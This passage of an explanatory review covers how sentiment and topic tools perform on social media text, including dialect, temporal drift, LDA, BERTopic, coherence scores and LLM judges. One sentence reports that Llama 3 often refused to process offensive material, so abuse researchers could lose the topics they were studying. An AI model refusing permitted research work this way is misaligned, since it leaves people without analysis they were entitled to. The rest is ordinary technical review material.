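| Reviews by people over 45 | 22% | 87.70% |
| Danish | 89% | 38.00% |
| Portuguese | 93% | 47.33% |
| Swedish | 92% | 37.09% |

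The tagger lost about 6 points on the first sample of tweets and 31 on the second. Someone who tested it on only one sample would have badly misjudged how well it worked on Twitter.

Unknown words don't seem to fully explain the differences in accuracy. Across all ten sets, accuracy tended to be lower where the share of unknown words was higher (a correlation of −0.70), but this result depended on the extreme cases. When Plank left out the second sample of tweets and the three foreign languages, the correlation was 0.23 and no longer statistically significant, though the six remaining sets were too few to rule out an effect. Reviews by people under 35 had the same share of unknown words as the newspaper test articles, yet the tagger was 11 points less accurate on them, so it must have had trouble with familiar words in unfamiliar arrangements. Plank also compared how often one part of speech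 follows another in each set. The second sample of tweets contained many unusual sequences, while the first was closer to the Wall Street Journal than any other set was.

Counting the words missing from a topic or sentiment tool's vocabulary therefore helps users detect extreme cases, such as text in a foreign language, but a low count is only weak evidence that the tool will be accurate.

### Word pieces and web-scale training

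Current language models rarely have unknown words in Plank's sense, because they split text into subword tokens, which are frequent words and fragments of words, down to single characters if necessary. "Suxx" might become "su" and "xx". The models can therefore represent any spelling, but may not have learned what it means. Adding character information to Plank's tagger raised accuracy on the harder tweets only from 66.37% to 67.16% and slightly lowered it on the easier ones.

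Pretraining on huge amounts of web text has probably helped more. A model trained on forums and social media can learn from many examples that "ur" is used like "your" or "you're". Most fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models also go directly from tokens to a label, so there is no separate tagger to make mistakes. But people still collect texts with language filters and keyword searches, which still make errors.

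Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, argues that when a prompted model misidentifies a language variety, the error still carries forward into its later judgements. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the variety of only 33.3% of 30 invented remarks in Standard English, Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin or a mixture. But when detailed guidance raised that figure to 73.3%, the model's accuracy on what the speaker intended stayed at 86.7%. This counts against Achi's claim, though 30 items labelled by one person cannot settle the question.

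### Dialect and mixed languages

Srirag and colleagues tested sentiment analysis directly. They fine-tuned nine models on each national variety of English and tested them on the same variety. All the Google reviews had two or four stars, since one-star and five-star reviews had proved too easy. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Texts | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
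| Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

A second annotator agreed with the first slightly more often on the Indian texts than on the Australian ones, so unreliable labels don't seem to explain the lower Indian scores. The gap on Google reviews may be exaggerated, however, because one model, Qwen2.5-72B, apparently failed to learn the task. It averaged only 0.45 on these reviews, about what a program would score by calling every review positive. The best model, from Mistral, was fairly stable in sentiment analysis when the researchers trained it on one variety and tested it on another.

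The researchers also examined texts that this model got wrong. They counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian examples, compared with 9 in 70 Australian examples. This suggests that dialect features may contribute to the errors, but the researchers did not count them in texts the model got right, which may contain just as many.

A cleaner design changes only the dialect. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, had native speakers and long-term residents of six regions rewrite 400 standard Vietnamese items, producing 2,400 dialect versions. Ten models then did four tasks, including identifying the emotion in a social media post. Average performance over all tasks fell by 2.82%.

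That average combines results that differ greatly between regions. On the emotion task, the ten models averaged 41% accuracy in standard Vietnamese and between 41% and 42% in four of the six dialect groups. In the other two, both from the north-central provinces, they averaged about 35%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 43% to 30% in both, while GPT-4o fell from 60% to 56% in one and did not change in the other. Some of the loss may come from the rewriting, since reviewers judged that only 72.1% of the new versions fully preserved the meaning. None of the ten models is recent, and nine are small.

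Several tests in English use software instead of people to rewrite the texts, so they can cover many more dialects. *Trans-EnV* converted six sets of test questions into 38 varieties of English and found that the accuracy of seven models fell by up to 46.3%. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), three models were given rewritten versions of questions they had answered correctly in standard American English. For Southern English, they got between 0.9% and 1.6% wrong on a set of science questions and between 7.4% and 16.9% wrong on a broad test of knowledge. Using only questions the models had already answered correctly overstates the harm from dialect, because a lucky guess that fails the second time counts as a loss and no gain is possible.

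Automatic rewriting can also produce text that nobody would write. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, deliberately tested a worst case by inserting dialect features at the highest density on record. Srirag and colleagues object more generally that such methods change grammar but miss much of the spelling, vocabulary and cultural reference of a real variety. The large losses in English are therefore better read as upper limits than as typical results, and they were measured on answering questions or handling email, not on identifying topic or sentiment.

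A stronger model does not always solve the problem. In *Lost in the Request*, the model that scored highest on ordinary requests was also significantly affected by the most kinds of rewording. GPT-4o, by contrast, was the most accurate model on standard Vietnamese and among the least affected by dialect. Users therefore have to measure the effect for their particular model and dialect.

Code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or sentence, is another difficulty. Some users switch languages to get offensive posts past keyword filters, according to *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of the field. Larger models seem to have a better grasp of how people mix languages. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) collected up to 1,000 real mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and altered each one slightly. Bilingual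 people consistently preferred the originals, and larger models were more consistent in giving the original a higher probability than the altered version. However, a model can recognise a natural sentence and still misjudge its sentiment.

### Change over time

A tool can also lose accuracy over time, even on the same forum with the same users. Thomas and colleagues found that the vocabulary, topics, grammar and meaning of web text all shift systematically, and that models do best on text from periods close to their training data. New events give people new things to talk about, and old words change their meaning. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) gives "sick" and "fire" as examples of words that can turn from negative to positive.

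The most thorough recent test of models on new words is *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which gathered 4,271 new Korean words and expressions, with the year each first appeared. It tested 21 models, some of them trained on data up to early 2026. One of the words, for a sudden awkward silence, takes one syllable from each of three older words. The table gives the 13 proprietary models' average accuracy on words from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

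| Task | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word on its own | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define it, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose it from four options to fill a gap in a sentence | 91.1% | 83.3% |

Models also struggle with words that appeared shortly before their cutoff. Each of the five models that the researchers tracked by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, presumably because few texts had used them yet. The drop in a topic or sentiment tool's accuracy is likely to be smaller than the first row suggests, because the tool needs only a rough idea of a new word and normally receives it inside a post, where context helps a great deal. A three-word post built around the new word is harder to classify because it provides little context.

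New events can suddenly reduce accuracy. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) applied existing sentiment models to 12,279 social media posts about major events and found maximum drops in accuracy of 23.4% for COVID-19 and 15.6% for elections.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured slower decay on 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. They trained models on all reviews up to a given date to predict star ratings from the text, then tested them on later periods. Error was the squared difference between predicted and actual stars, averaged so that each rating counted equally. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, decayed fastest. In the worst case their error rose by 0.128 to about 0.82, equivalent to being off by roughly 0.91 of a star instead of 0.83. Pretrained models such as BERT, used unchanged except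 for a small added output layer, mostly decayed less. The error of the steadiest model, DeBERTa-v3, rose by only 0.043.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that users should consider how long a model will run before retraining, because the most accurate model at the start is often the least stable. Their figures support this only when that time is long. The unchanged pretrained models started with errors of at least 0.81, so they were still less accurate than the recurrent networks on average over all later periods.

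Topic classification declined only slightly in the same study. When the models sorted scientific papers into seven subject categories, most lost around 3 points from a starting score of 97 to 98. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random paper from a category above a random paper from outside it. This measure doesn't depend on how common each category is, so it would not reflect the errors that occur when those proportions change (label shift) and a user has to choose a cut-off.

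Earlier work also found that decay depends on the task. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) reported that it varied widely across eight tasks in four domains. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found that performance fell roughly linearly with each year between the training and test data, and that this trend was clearer for classifying political affiliation than for some other tasks. It also found that models trained on one month's news did relatively well on news from the same month in other years.

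Accuracy on some tasks may hardly decline over time. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, asked models whether a given user had written a given tweet. GPT-4's F1 was 0.85 both on older tweets and on tweets from after its training cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better on the newer ones. However, the newer tweets came from different users, and recognising an author's style may depend less on current events than judging sentiment does.

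### Normalising the text first

One response to this variety is to normalise the text, which means rewriting it in standard language before analysis. A normaliser would turn "dats why" into "that's why", and an existing tool could then process the result. The approach is attractive because it requires no changes to the tool and no new sentiment or topic labels.

Eisenstein objects that normalising text requires someone to choose a norm. For example, "flvr" could become "flavor" or "flavour". One well-known dataset corrects "ain" only as far as "ain't", which would hardly appear in the Wall Street Journal outside a quotation. It also leaves "imma" unchanged because it stands for several words ("I'm going to"), so even a system with a perfect score on the dataset would leave much of the text non-standard.

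Unusual spelling also often carries meaning. If a program changes "bro" to "brother" in Silverman's post, she might seem to be addressing a relative or a monk. The joke also depends on her playing someone who ends sentences with "bro". Stretched words such as "coooolllllll" tend to signal opinion and emotion, so shortening them removes evidence that a sentiment tool could use.

People don't seem to write this way only because they can't spell or have run out of space, which strengthens this argument. Eisenstein cites a study that found no significant difference in literacy between people who use non-standard words in text messages and people who don't. To test whether space was the reason, Eisenstein compared the lengths of tweets written when the limit was 140 characters. Tweets containing "about" averaged 88.9 characters and those containing "bout" averaged 74.5, so tweets with the shorter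 spelling had plenty of room left on average.

Normalising can still improve results. Tran and colleagues cite a collection of over 13,000 sentence pairs from all 63 Vietnamese provinces, whose creators found that converting dialect into standard Vietnamese improved sentiment analysis. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* describes a similar approach in which a large language model translates code-switched posts before classifying their sentiment. These results are compatible with Eisenstein's objection. If a tool was trained on little text in a dialect, standardising the text may help more than the lost nuance hurts, whereas a model trained on large amounts of social media text may already make good use of "bro" and the extra letters in "coooolllllll".

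## Topic identification when the subject matter is open

Even when a tool handles a post's spelling and dialect, its user may not get the topic they wanted, because people use "topic identification" for three different tasks. Classification assigns a text to one topic from a predefined list. Discovery derives topics from a whole collection of texts without such a list. Naming produces a short description of what a single text is about.

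Suppose a post about a football club reads "Rovers paid less tax last year than my local bakery". With the four topics of AG News (world, sport, business, and science and technology), a classifier could reasonably choose "sport" or "business". None of the labels is specific to tax, so whoever set up the list has to decide whether to classify posts by what they mention or by the point they make. A classifier trained on news would probably favour "sport", since clubs' names mostly appear in sports stories.

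In topic discovery, the topic a post is assigned to depends on the other posts in the collection. On a fans' forum, where almost every post mentions a club, the word "tax" sets apart a post about how little tax football clubs pay, so it may be grouped with posts about money. Among posts by the general public, the same post may be grouped with match reports. A program that names topics could return "football clubs' low tax bills", which covers both subjects.

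Mistakes are also easier to define in classification than in discovery. Classification has a right answer once there is a rule for assigning topics, but several sets of discovered topics may describe a collection equally well, and several names may suit one post. Someone who wants to count complaints about tax needs classification, with a list of topics that includes tax. Discovery is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what people are complaining about.

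### Fixed lists and forced choices

Many classifiers have no way to answer "none of these". A typical one calculates a score s for each of K labels and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(label k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)]

Suppose a post about growing tomatoes scores −1 for science and technology, −2 for sport, −2.5 for business and −3 for world news. The classifier converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, in this case 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%, and labels the post science and technology. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. The output therefore can't distinguish a post that resembles none of the topics from one that resembles all of them.

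In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that sorts speeches in European parliaments into the 21 policy topics the Comparative Agendas Project uses to track political attention. To handle speeches outside these topics, they added an "Other" label, which covers meeting arrangements, personal stories and quarrels. They also replaced the topic with "Mix" whenever the classifier's highest probability was below 0.60. The "Mix" rule set aside 9% of the English test speeches, and macro-F1 was 0.76 on the rest, compared with 0.72 on all of them.

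An "Other" label helps only if the tool uses it often enough. The researchers had GPT-4o label a large sample of speeches, then picked 40 test speeches for each of its 22 labels, so GPT-4o had labeled at most 40 of the Bosnian test speeches "Other". The human annotator gave that label to 10.4% of the 824 speeches, or about 86. GPT-4o therefore assigned a policy topic to at least 46 speeches that the annotator thought had none. The Bosnian debates were less structured than the others and contained more vague borderline cases, so they are probably the closest of the four test sets to forum posts.

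Social media researchers have to allow for even more posts that fit no topic. In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), a prompted model first separated out "Non-Political" posts, then sorted the rest into topics, again with an "Other" category to avoid assigning posts arbitrarily.

Prompted models can also return a label that isn't on the list. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, the worst model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, made up labels for 8% of news articles. Four others did so for under 1%. A fine-tuned classifier cannot make this mistake because it only outputs probabilities for the labels it was trained on.

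### Labels that overlap

Other errors arise because several labels seem to fit. In the Manifesto Project, a long-running effort in political science, trained coders split election manifestos into short statements and give each one a code. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, asked eight prompted models to reproduce this coding, which has 56 codes in seven broad domains such as "Economy". The table shows how often each model chose the right code, and how often it chose at least a code from the right domain, on the same 30,000 statements.

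| Model | Right code | Right domain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.3% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34.1% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31.9% | 56.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 30.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen Flash | 30.7% | 54.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.0% | 38.1% |

These scores probably understate what prompted models can do. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, and Li and Fang ran them with little or no reasoning. They also gave the models one statement at a time, without its context, and rare codes were more common in the test than in real manifestos.

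People find the task hard too. In an earlier study of manifesto excerpts, coders agreed with the project's master coding on an average of 47% of statements in the British excerpts and 60% in the New Zealand ones. The project's own coders gave identical wording different codes in 161 of the 590 cases where a statement appeared more than once in the same manifesto.

To find out where the errors came from, Li and Fang told the four cheaper models the correct domain and listed only its codes. The models still chose the right code only 50% to 55% of the time. Many of the errors must therefore come from confusing neighbouring codes, such as "Equality: Positive" and "Welfare State Expansion".

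Stronger models are not always more accurate at these boundaries. The most frequent error for all eight models was coding statements against economic growth as "Environmental Protection". The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models miscoded 60% to 64% of such statements this way, compared with 38% to 51% for their cheaper counterparts. Perhaps the stronger models are better at detecting that a statement concerns the environment, but the project's rules put these statements in a different category.

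As with the LitCovid articles, a fine-tuned classifier did better than prompted models. On a separate set of 51,716 statements, a classifier trained on the project's own coding chose the right code 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best of the four cheaper prompted models. Li and Fang did not test the stronger models on that set. Better instructions may also help. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), researchers classifying the titles of US congressional bills added notes to the codebook's label descriptions, based on expert knowledge and small trials. They had noticed, for example, that models overused the label "health".

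Overlapping labels also make individual results unstable. When Li and Fang reversed the order of the codes within each domain in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points, but the model assigned a different code to 24% of the statements. A user who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice these changes.

### From manifestos to parliamentary speeches

Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli tested how well a topic classifier carries over from one kind of political text to another. They trained it on about 115,000 English-language manifesto statements from six countries, using the frequencies of words and phrases up to three words long. The Manifesto Project's codes often record a position as well as a subject, so the researchers merged pairs of codes such as those for positive and negative statements about multiculturalism. That left 44 topics, which they also grouped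 into 8 broad ones. The project's New Zealand coder then labelled 4,165 speeches given in that country's parliament between 1987 and 2002.

| | Manifesto statements held back from training | Parliamentary speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 44 topics: first choice correct | 54% | 41% |
| 44 topics: correct topic among first three | 77% | 65% |
| 44 topics: always guessing the most common | 13% | 19% |
| 8 topics: first choice correct | 64% | 51% |
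| 8 topics: correct topic among first three | 91% | 82% |
| 8 topics: always guessing the most common | 31% | 26% |

The classifier was about 13 percentage points less accurate on speeches than on manifestos, whether it used 44 topics or 8 broad ones, but the loss varied widely by topic. It found 77% of manifesto statements about education and 75% of speeches about it, and it recognised law and order better in speeches than in manifestos. It never correctly identified ten of the rarer topics in speeches, and it found at least half of the relevant speeches for only seven of the 44 topics. With the 8 broad topics, it found 74% of manifesto statements about the economy but 54% of speeches about it, and it labelled a quarter of the economic speeches "political system".

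Vocabulary explains only part of the loss of accuracy. A speech may cover several ideas, while a manifesto statement is meant to contain one, so any tool will find it harder to choose a single topic for a speech. The same problem would arise in moving from short posts to long ones on the same forum.

The researchers also found that when the classifier handled a topic badly in held-back manifesto statements, it generally handled that topic badly in speeches too. A user can therefore rule out some topics without labelling any new text, although high accuracy on a topic in the old texts does not guarantee high accuracy in the new ones.

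Labels from the target collection can be far more useful than a larger number from elsewhere. A follow-up, *topic classification for political texts with pretrained language models*, found that pretrained models fine-tuned on 10% of a small labelled set from the target collection beat the classifiers trained on large amounts of text from elsewhere. With 70% of the set, the pretrained models beat those classifiers by 27%. The pretrained models were more powerful to begin with, so relevant labels may not account for the whole gain.

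Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared classifiers that all started from similar pretrained networks, which largely avoids this problem. Their own classifier, trained on parliamentary speeches, scored a macro-F1 of 0.72 on English speeches. Nine ready-made classifiers for the same 21 topics, trained on other collections, scored between 0.52 and 0.64. The one trained on social media scored 0.57. Surprisingly, one trained on a different collection of parliamentary speeches scored 0.64, no better than one trained on party documents.

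Matching the genre was therefore not enough. A likely reason is that the new classifier had learned the same label definitions that the test used. GPT-4o labelled the new classifier's training speeches using the descriptions that the human annotator followed, while the older classifiers learned from coders in other projects. The gap is probably due to both unfamiliar texts and concept shift, in which the correct label for the same text changes.

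### Latent Dirichlet allocation

A fixed list can only find topics that someone thought to include. A topic model instead derives topics from the collection. The classic one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003. It treats a topic as a set of word probabilities and a document as a mixture of topics. In its usual form, it assumes that a collection came about in three steps:

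1. For each of K topics, draw a set of word probabilities, β_k, from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to 1.
2. For each document d, draw its topic proportions, θ_d, from another Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each word position in the document, draw a topic at random according to θ_d, then draw a word according to that topic's β_k.

The probability that any given word in document d is w is then

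p(w | d) = θ_d1 β_1w + θ_d2 β_2w + … + θ_dK β_Kw

For example, a document might be 70% about football and 30% about tax. If "club" has a probability of 0.04 in the football topic and 0.001 in the tax topic, the probability that any given word in the document is "club" is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0283.

People don't write this way, but the assumption lets an algorithm work backwards from the words alone to find topics and proportions that would make each document's words likely. The user chooses the number of topics, K, and has to interpret the results. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a topic in US legislation whose most probable words include "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient", which a reader would probably call healthcare.

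The algorithm starts from random values, so two runs on the same texts can produce different topics. In *Narrative Shift Detection*, Lange, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) fitted the model many times and kept the run most similar, on average, to the others. This protects against an unlucky run, but the topics from the chosen run may still be poor.

### Why ten words are too few

LDA learns which words belong together from how often they occur in the same documents. Short posts provide very little of this evidence. Compare the earlier post with another invented one of the same length:

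- "Rovers paid less tax last year than my local bakery"
- "How are these millionaire strikers still allowed to dodge HMRC"

A reader who knows that HMRC is the British tax office will see that both posts complain about football and tax. But the posts have no words in common. If the user removes very common words, as is usual, the first post is left with "Rovers", "paid", "tax", "year", "local" and "bakery", and the second with "millionaire", "strikers", "allowed", "dodge" and "HMRC".

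A text with n different words contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, so the first post has 15 pairs and the second has 10. None of these pairs links "tax" to "HMRC" or "Rovers" to "strikers". A newspaper article with 300 different words has 44,850 pairs, and an article on this subject would probably include both of the missing ones. LDA can connect the two posts only if enough other posts link these words. A very large collection may do so for common words, but not for rare names, new slang or unusual spellings.

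The algorithm also has to estimate each post's topic proportions from five or six words. If "Rovers" suggests one topic and "tax" another, words like "year" and "local" hardly help it estimate how much of the post belongs to each.

### Clustering posts by meaning

BERTopic, which Grootendorst published in 2022, avoids the need for shared words by using a network that has already learned from other texts which words have similar meanings. Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data*, describe its four steps:

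1. A pretrained model, Sentence-BERT, converts each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A method called UMAP compresses these lists to a few numbers each, while trying to keep similar posts close together.
3. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for regions where posts are densely packed. The user sets the smallest acceptable cluster but not the number of clusters.
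4. A formula picks out keywords for each cluster.

The formula in step 4 compares a word's frequency within a cluster to its frequency overall:

weight = (frequency in the cluster) × log(1 + A / frequency in all clusters)

A is the average number of words per cluster. A word such as "tax" gets a high weight in a cluster if it is common there and rare elsewhere. These keywords describe a cluster only after the algorithm has formed it, whereas in LDA the word probabilities help define a topic.

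The two posts about football and tax could now be grouped together even though they share no words, if the pretrained model has learned what "HMRC" and "strikers" mean. The method therefore depends on how well that model handles the language of the posts, so dialects and new words cause difficulty here too.

HDBSCAN can also leave posts unclustered. It assigns posts in sparse regions to an outlier class, which BERTopic numbers −1. This avoids forcing unusual posts into topics that may not fit them, but it makes it harder to say how common a topic is. If 4,000 of 10,000 posts are outliers and 600 are in a cluster about tax, the cluster makes up 6% of all posts but 10% of those with a topic, and some of the outliers may be about tax as well. Users can move outliers to the nearest cluster afterwards, but this can put posts in topics that don't fit them.

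The standard procedure assigns each post at most one topic, so the Rovers post can count as football or tax but not both. Hoyle and colleagues found that this sometimes caused BERTopic to miss documents relevant to a topic.

### Asking a language model for topics

A third approach is to have a large language model propose topics in words. Pham and colleagues published a well-known version, TopicGPT, in 2024. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (Li, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2026) and Janssens and colleagues both describe it. The model first reads a sample of documents and generates topics for them. The program then merges near-duplicate topics, and the model assigns the refined topics to documents across the collection.

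For the post about Rovers, the model might generate the topic "corporate tax avoidance" even if none of those words appears in the post. The process starts with naming the topics of individual texts, moves on to topic discovery, and ends with classifying texts into a list the model generated.

The results are easier to read than lists of keywords, but Li and colleagues point out that the assignments are yes-or-no, without probabilities. A user can't tell whether the model was nearly sure or almost guessing. The right level of detail is also unclear, since "sport", "football" and "football clubs' taxes" can all correctly describe the same text. Users can supply sample topics to show the level they want, but the more they supply, the closer they come to a fixed list.

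Prompted discovery may also work better on collections that already have a clear subject. In *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis*, Boissier, Sen and Rychkova (2026) used GPT-5 to find topics in batches of documents, merge the results and label them. They tested this method on eight programming courses and 40 research papers from related fields. They dropped a planned test on 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups, because its variety produced too much noise for clear topics to emerge. A general forum is likely to be just as varied, so success on the courses and papers is little evidence that the method would work there.

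### Coherence scores

Without a list of correct answers, researchers need another way to judge discovered topics. The most common is coherence, meaning how well a topic's top words go together. An automatic coherence score estimates this by counting how often the words occur together in a reference collection. For two words i and j, one popular score, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), is

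NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts that contain word i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both words. NPMI is 1 if the words only occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose "tax" occurs in 4% of texts, "revenue" in 2%, and both in 0.8%. By chance, both would occur in 0.08%, a tenth of the actual figure, so NPMI is log(10) / −log(0.008), or about 0.48. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

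Researchers had reason to be careful with automatic scores even before this one became popular. In 2009 Chang and colleagues introduced word intrusion, a test in which people see five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and try to spot the odd one out. "Striker" is easy to spot in "tax, revenue, budget, striker, treasury, rates", but if the topic makes no sense, people can only guess. They compared the results with the usual automatic measure of the time, how well a model predicted the words of unseen documents. Models that predicted better sometimes had topics that made less sense to people.

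Researchers adopted coherence scores partly as an easier substitute for such human tests, but the scores have a similar weakness. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared them with word intrusion and with people's ratings of topics, for one classical model and two neural ones. The automatic scores ranked one model above the others where the human results showed no clear winner. Researchers had developed the scores for classical models, then used them to argue that neural models were better without checking them against human judgements of neural models.

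A sensible list of keywords doesn't show that a topic contains the right documents, so *ProxAnn*, by Hoyle and colleagues, also tested the documents. For each topic, at least four people looked at the keywords and seven of the documents, then wrote a label. They scored seven more documents from 1 to 5 on how well each fitted the label, and ranked them. A good model would give a high probability to the documents that people thought fitted best.

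LDA's rankings of Wikipedia articles matched people's most closely and BERTopic's least, with several BERTopic topics ranking articles in roughly the opposite order. NPMI was almost useless for picking out good topics. Its correlation with the human scores for fit was −0.15 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on summaries of US bills (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). The study covered only eight topics per model in each collection, and both collections consist of edited texts, many of them much longer than a post, so LDA's good result is weak evidence of how it would do on ten-word posts.

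Two studies also found that coherence scores can mislead. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), BERTopic scored 0.900 on a word-intrusion task with a specialised collection, despite having the second-lowest automatic coherence. The confidence intervals were too wide for a firm ranking of models. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) found that, for topics that change over time, the relationship between coherence scores and human judgements varied considerably between models and collections. The scores may therefore be informative on one collection and not on another, so a user can't correct for the problem by trusting all of them a little less.

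### Language models as judges

Some researchers now use a language model for the human part of the test. Hoyle and colleagues gave several models the same labelling and scoring tasks as their human participants. When scoring single documents, the version of GPT-4o they used was at least as close to the other participants as a randomly chosen person 56% of the time on Wikipedia and 65% on bills. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the figures were 22% and 30%.

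Ranking whole topics from best to worst was harder. The best model's correlation with people was 0.48 on Wikipedia and 0.34 on bills. These correlations are modest, but they are higher than those between one person and the average of the others, which were 0.41 on Wikipedia and 0.09 on bills. So a good language model can replace one participant in such a test, though neither ranks topics precisely.

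*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) proposes a simpler task for the judge. The judge receives a document and the topics that two models assigned to it, and chooses the set that describes the document better. Many such comparisons produce a ranking of the models. Unlike NPMI, this method can compare topic models with different vocabularies.

The judge's task makes a large difference. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a GPT model rated only how well a topic's words went together. It rated four topics "very related", although people interpreted those topics differently. A judge that is also given documents is more likely to detect such problems. Using similar language models to propose and judge topics adds another risk, because both may be biased toward the same kind of tidy label.

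### Recent studies of social media posts

Much recent work on social media posts relies on coherence scores, so the weaknesses of these scores matter. In *Identifying Public Response Topics to CDC COVID-19 Communications on Social Media*, Xin, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models rephrase 25,027 replies to posts by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in two ways before looking for topics. One version only corrected the grammar, while the other turned slang into formal English and spelled out vague references such as "this shot".

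With the formal version, coherence measured by C_V, a measure related to NPMI, rose from 0.31 to 0.50 for LDA and from 0.41 to 0.47 for BERTopic. LDA presumably gained more because it depends on shared words, while BERTopic could already match posts with different wording. The average reply grew only from 27.3 to 28.1 words, so the improvement came mainly from more uniform wording rather than longer texts.

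More uniform wording helps a topic model, but it also makes the coherence score harder to interpret. Coherence is higher when words occur together, and rewriting thousands of replies in the same formal style makes the same words occur together more often. The increase therefore doesn't show how much closer the topics came to what people meant. Rephrasing can also introduce guesses. A model might expand the post about Rovers to "Rovers Football Club paid less corporation tax", which would help to connect it with similar posts, but the writer never said which tax. The researchers instructed the models not to add information. They also checked the topics by reading them, which is a better test of whether the method is useful than the scores are.

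Janssens and colleagues addressed BERTopic's tendency to produce too many overlapping topics on social media. They had a language model repeatedly pick the two most similar topics, which the program then merged. They tested this on about 43,000 tweets by Donald Trump, 179,000 about COVID-19 and 40,000 related to cyberbullying, and compared it with raising the minimum cluster size.

They measured coherence (NPMI) and diversity, the share of the topics' top words that are unique. Diversity was higher than with the simpler method on all three sets, partly because merging topics with similar keywords automatically removes repeated words. Coherence was often higher on the first two sets but lower on the cyberbullying tweets. One model, Llama 3, also often refused to process offensive material, so a user studying abuse could lose the topics they were looking for.

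Li and colleagues used stronger evidence, because they compared topics with labels from people. They asked small language models to name each text's theme in one word, and recorded how probable each word in a 2,000-word vocabulary was as the answer. They then trained topic models to predict these probabilities instead of the words in the text. A post about a hockey transfer could count as evidence for "hockey" even if it never used the word, which addresses the shortage of shared words in short posts.

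They tested the method on tweets, short programming questions and the 20 Newsgroups posts that Boissier and colleagues had found too varied. One of their measures was purity, the share of texts whose human label is the most common one in their discovered topic. All 15 combinations of topic model and language model had significantly higher purity than LDA, BERTopic and the other existing methods on all three collections. But the researchers used only tweets with a single label, which excludes posts that mix subjects. A useful topic can also lower purity if it cuts across the human labels, as a topic about football clubs' taxes would if people had labelled half of its posts "sport" and the other half "business".

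## What sentiment means, and why word polarity changes with the domain

Researchers and developers use the word "sentiment" for at least five different things, and a tool that measures one of them accurately can be wrong about the others. For example, readers might disagree about whether the post "Rovers paid less tax last year than my local bakery" is about football or tax, but most would agree that its writer is annoyed. A sentiment label for the post could still record something other than that annoyance.

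### Five things a score can measure

Suppose someone posts this after a campaigner's death: "Nobody fought the hospital closure harder than Ruth, and we lost her on Sunday."

| What the label records | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's feeling | Negative | The writer is grieving |
| The reader's reaction | Varies | Ruth's friends will be sad, but a stranger may admire her or feel nothing |
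| The evaluation of a target, here Ruth | Positive | The writer praises her |
| The pleasantness of the events | Negative | A woman has died and a hospital faces closure |
| The writer's stance on the closure | Against | The writer admires Ruth for fighting it |

The last label also depends on the target's wording. If the target were "keeping the hospital open", the same post would be "for". A word list that scores "fought" and "lost" as negative would label the post negative, which correctly describes the writer's feeling and the events. But anyone using that label to measure Ruth's reputation would count a eulogy as criticism.

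Mohammad (2016) describes real cases of this kind in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*. A politician who tweets about a rival's past misconduct has a low opinion of the rival but may be delighted by the news. "France beat Germany" is good news for one team's supporters and bad news for the other's. When Finland beat Russia at ice hockey in the 2014 Winter Olympics, people around the world mostly tweeted that Russia had lost. Mohammad explains that the Russian team had most of the attention because it was strong and playing at home, and that people were not criticising it.

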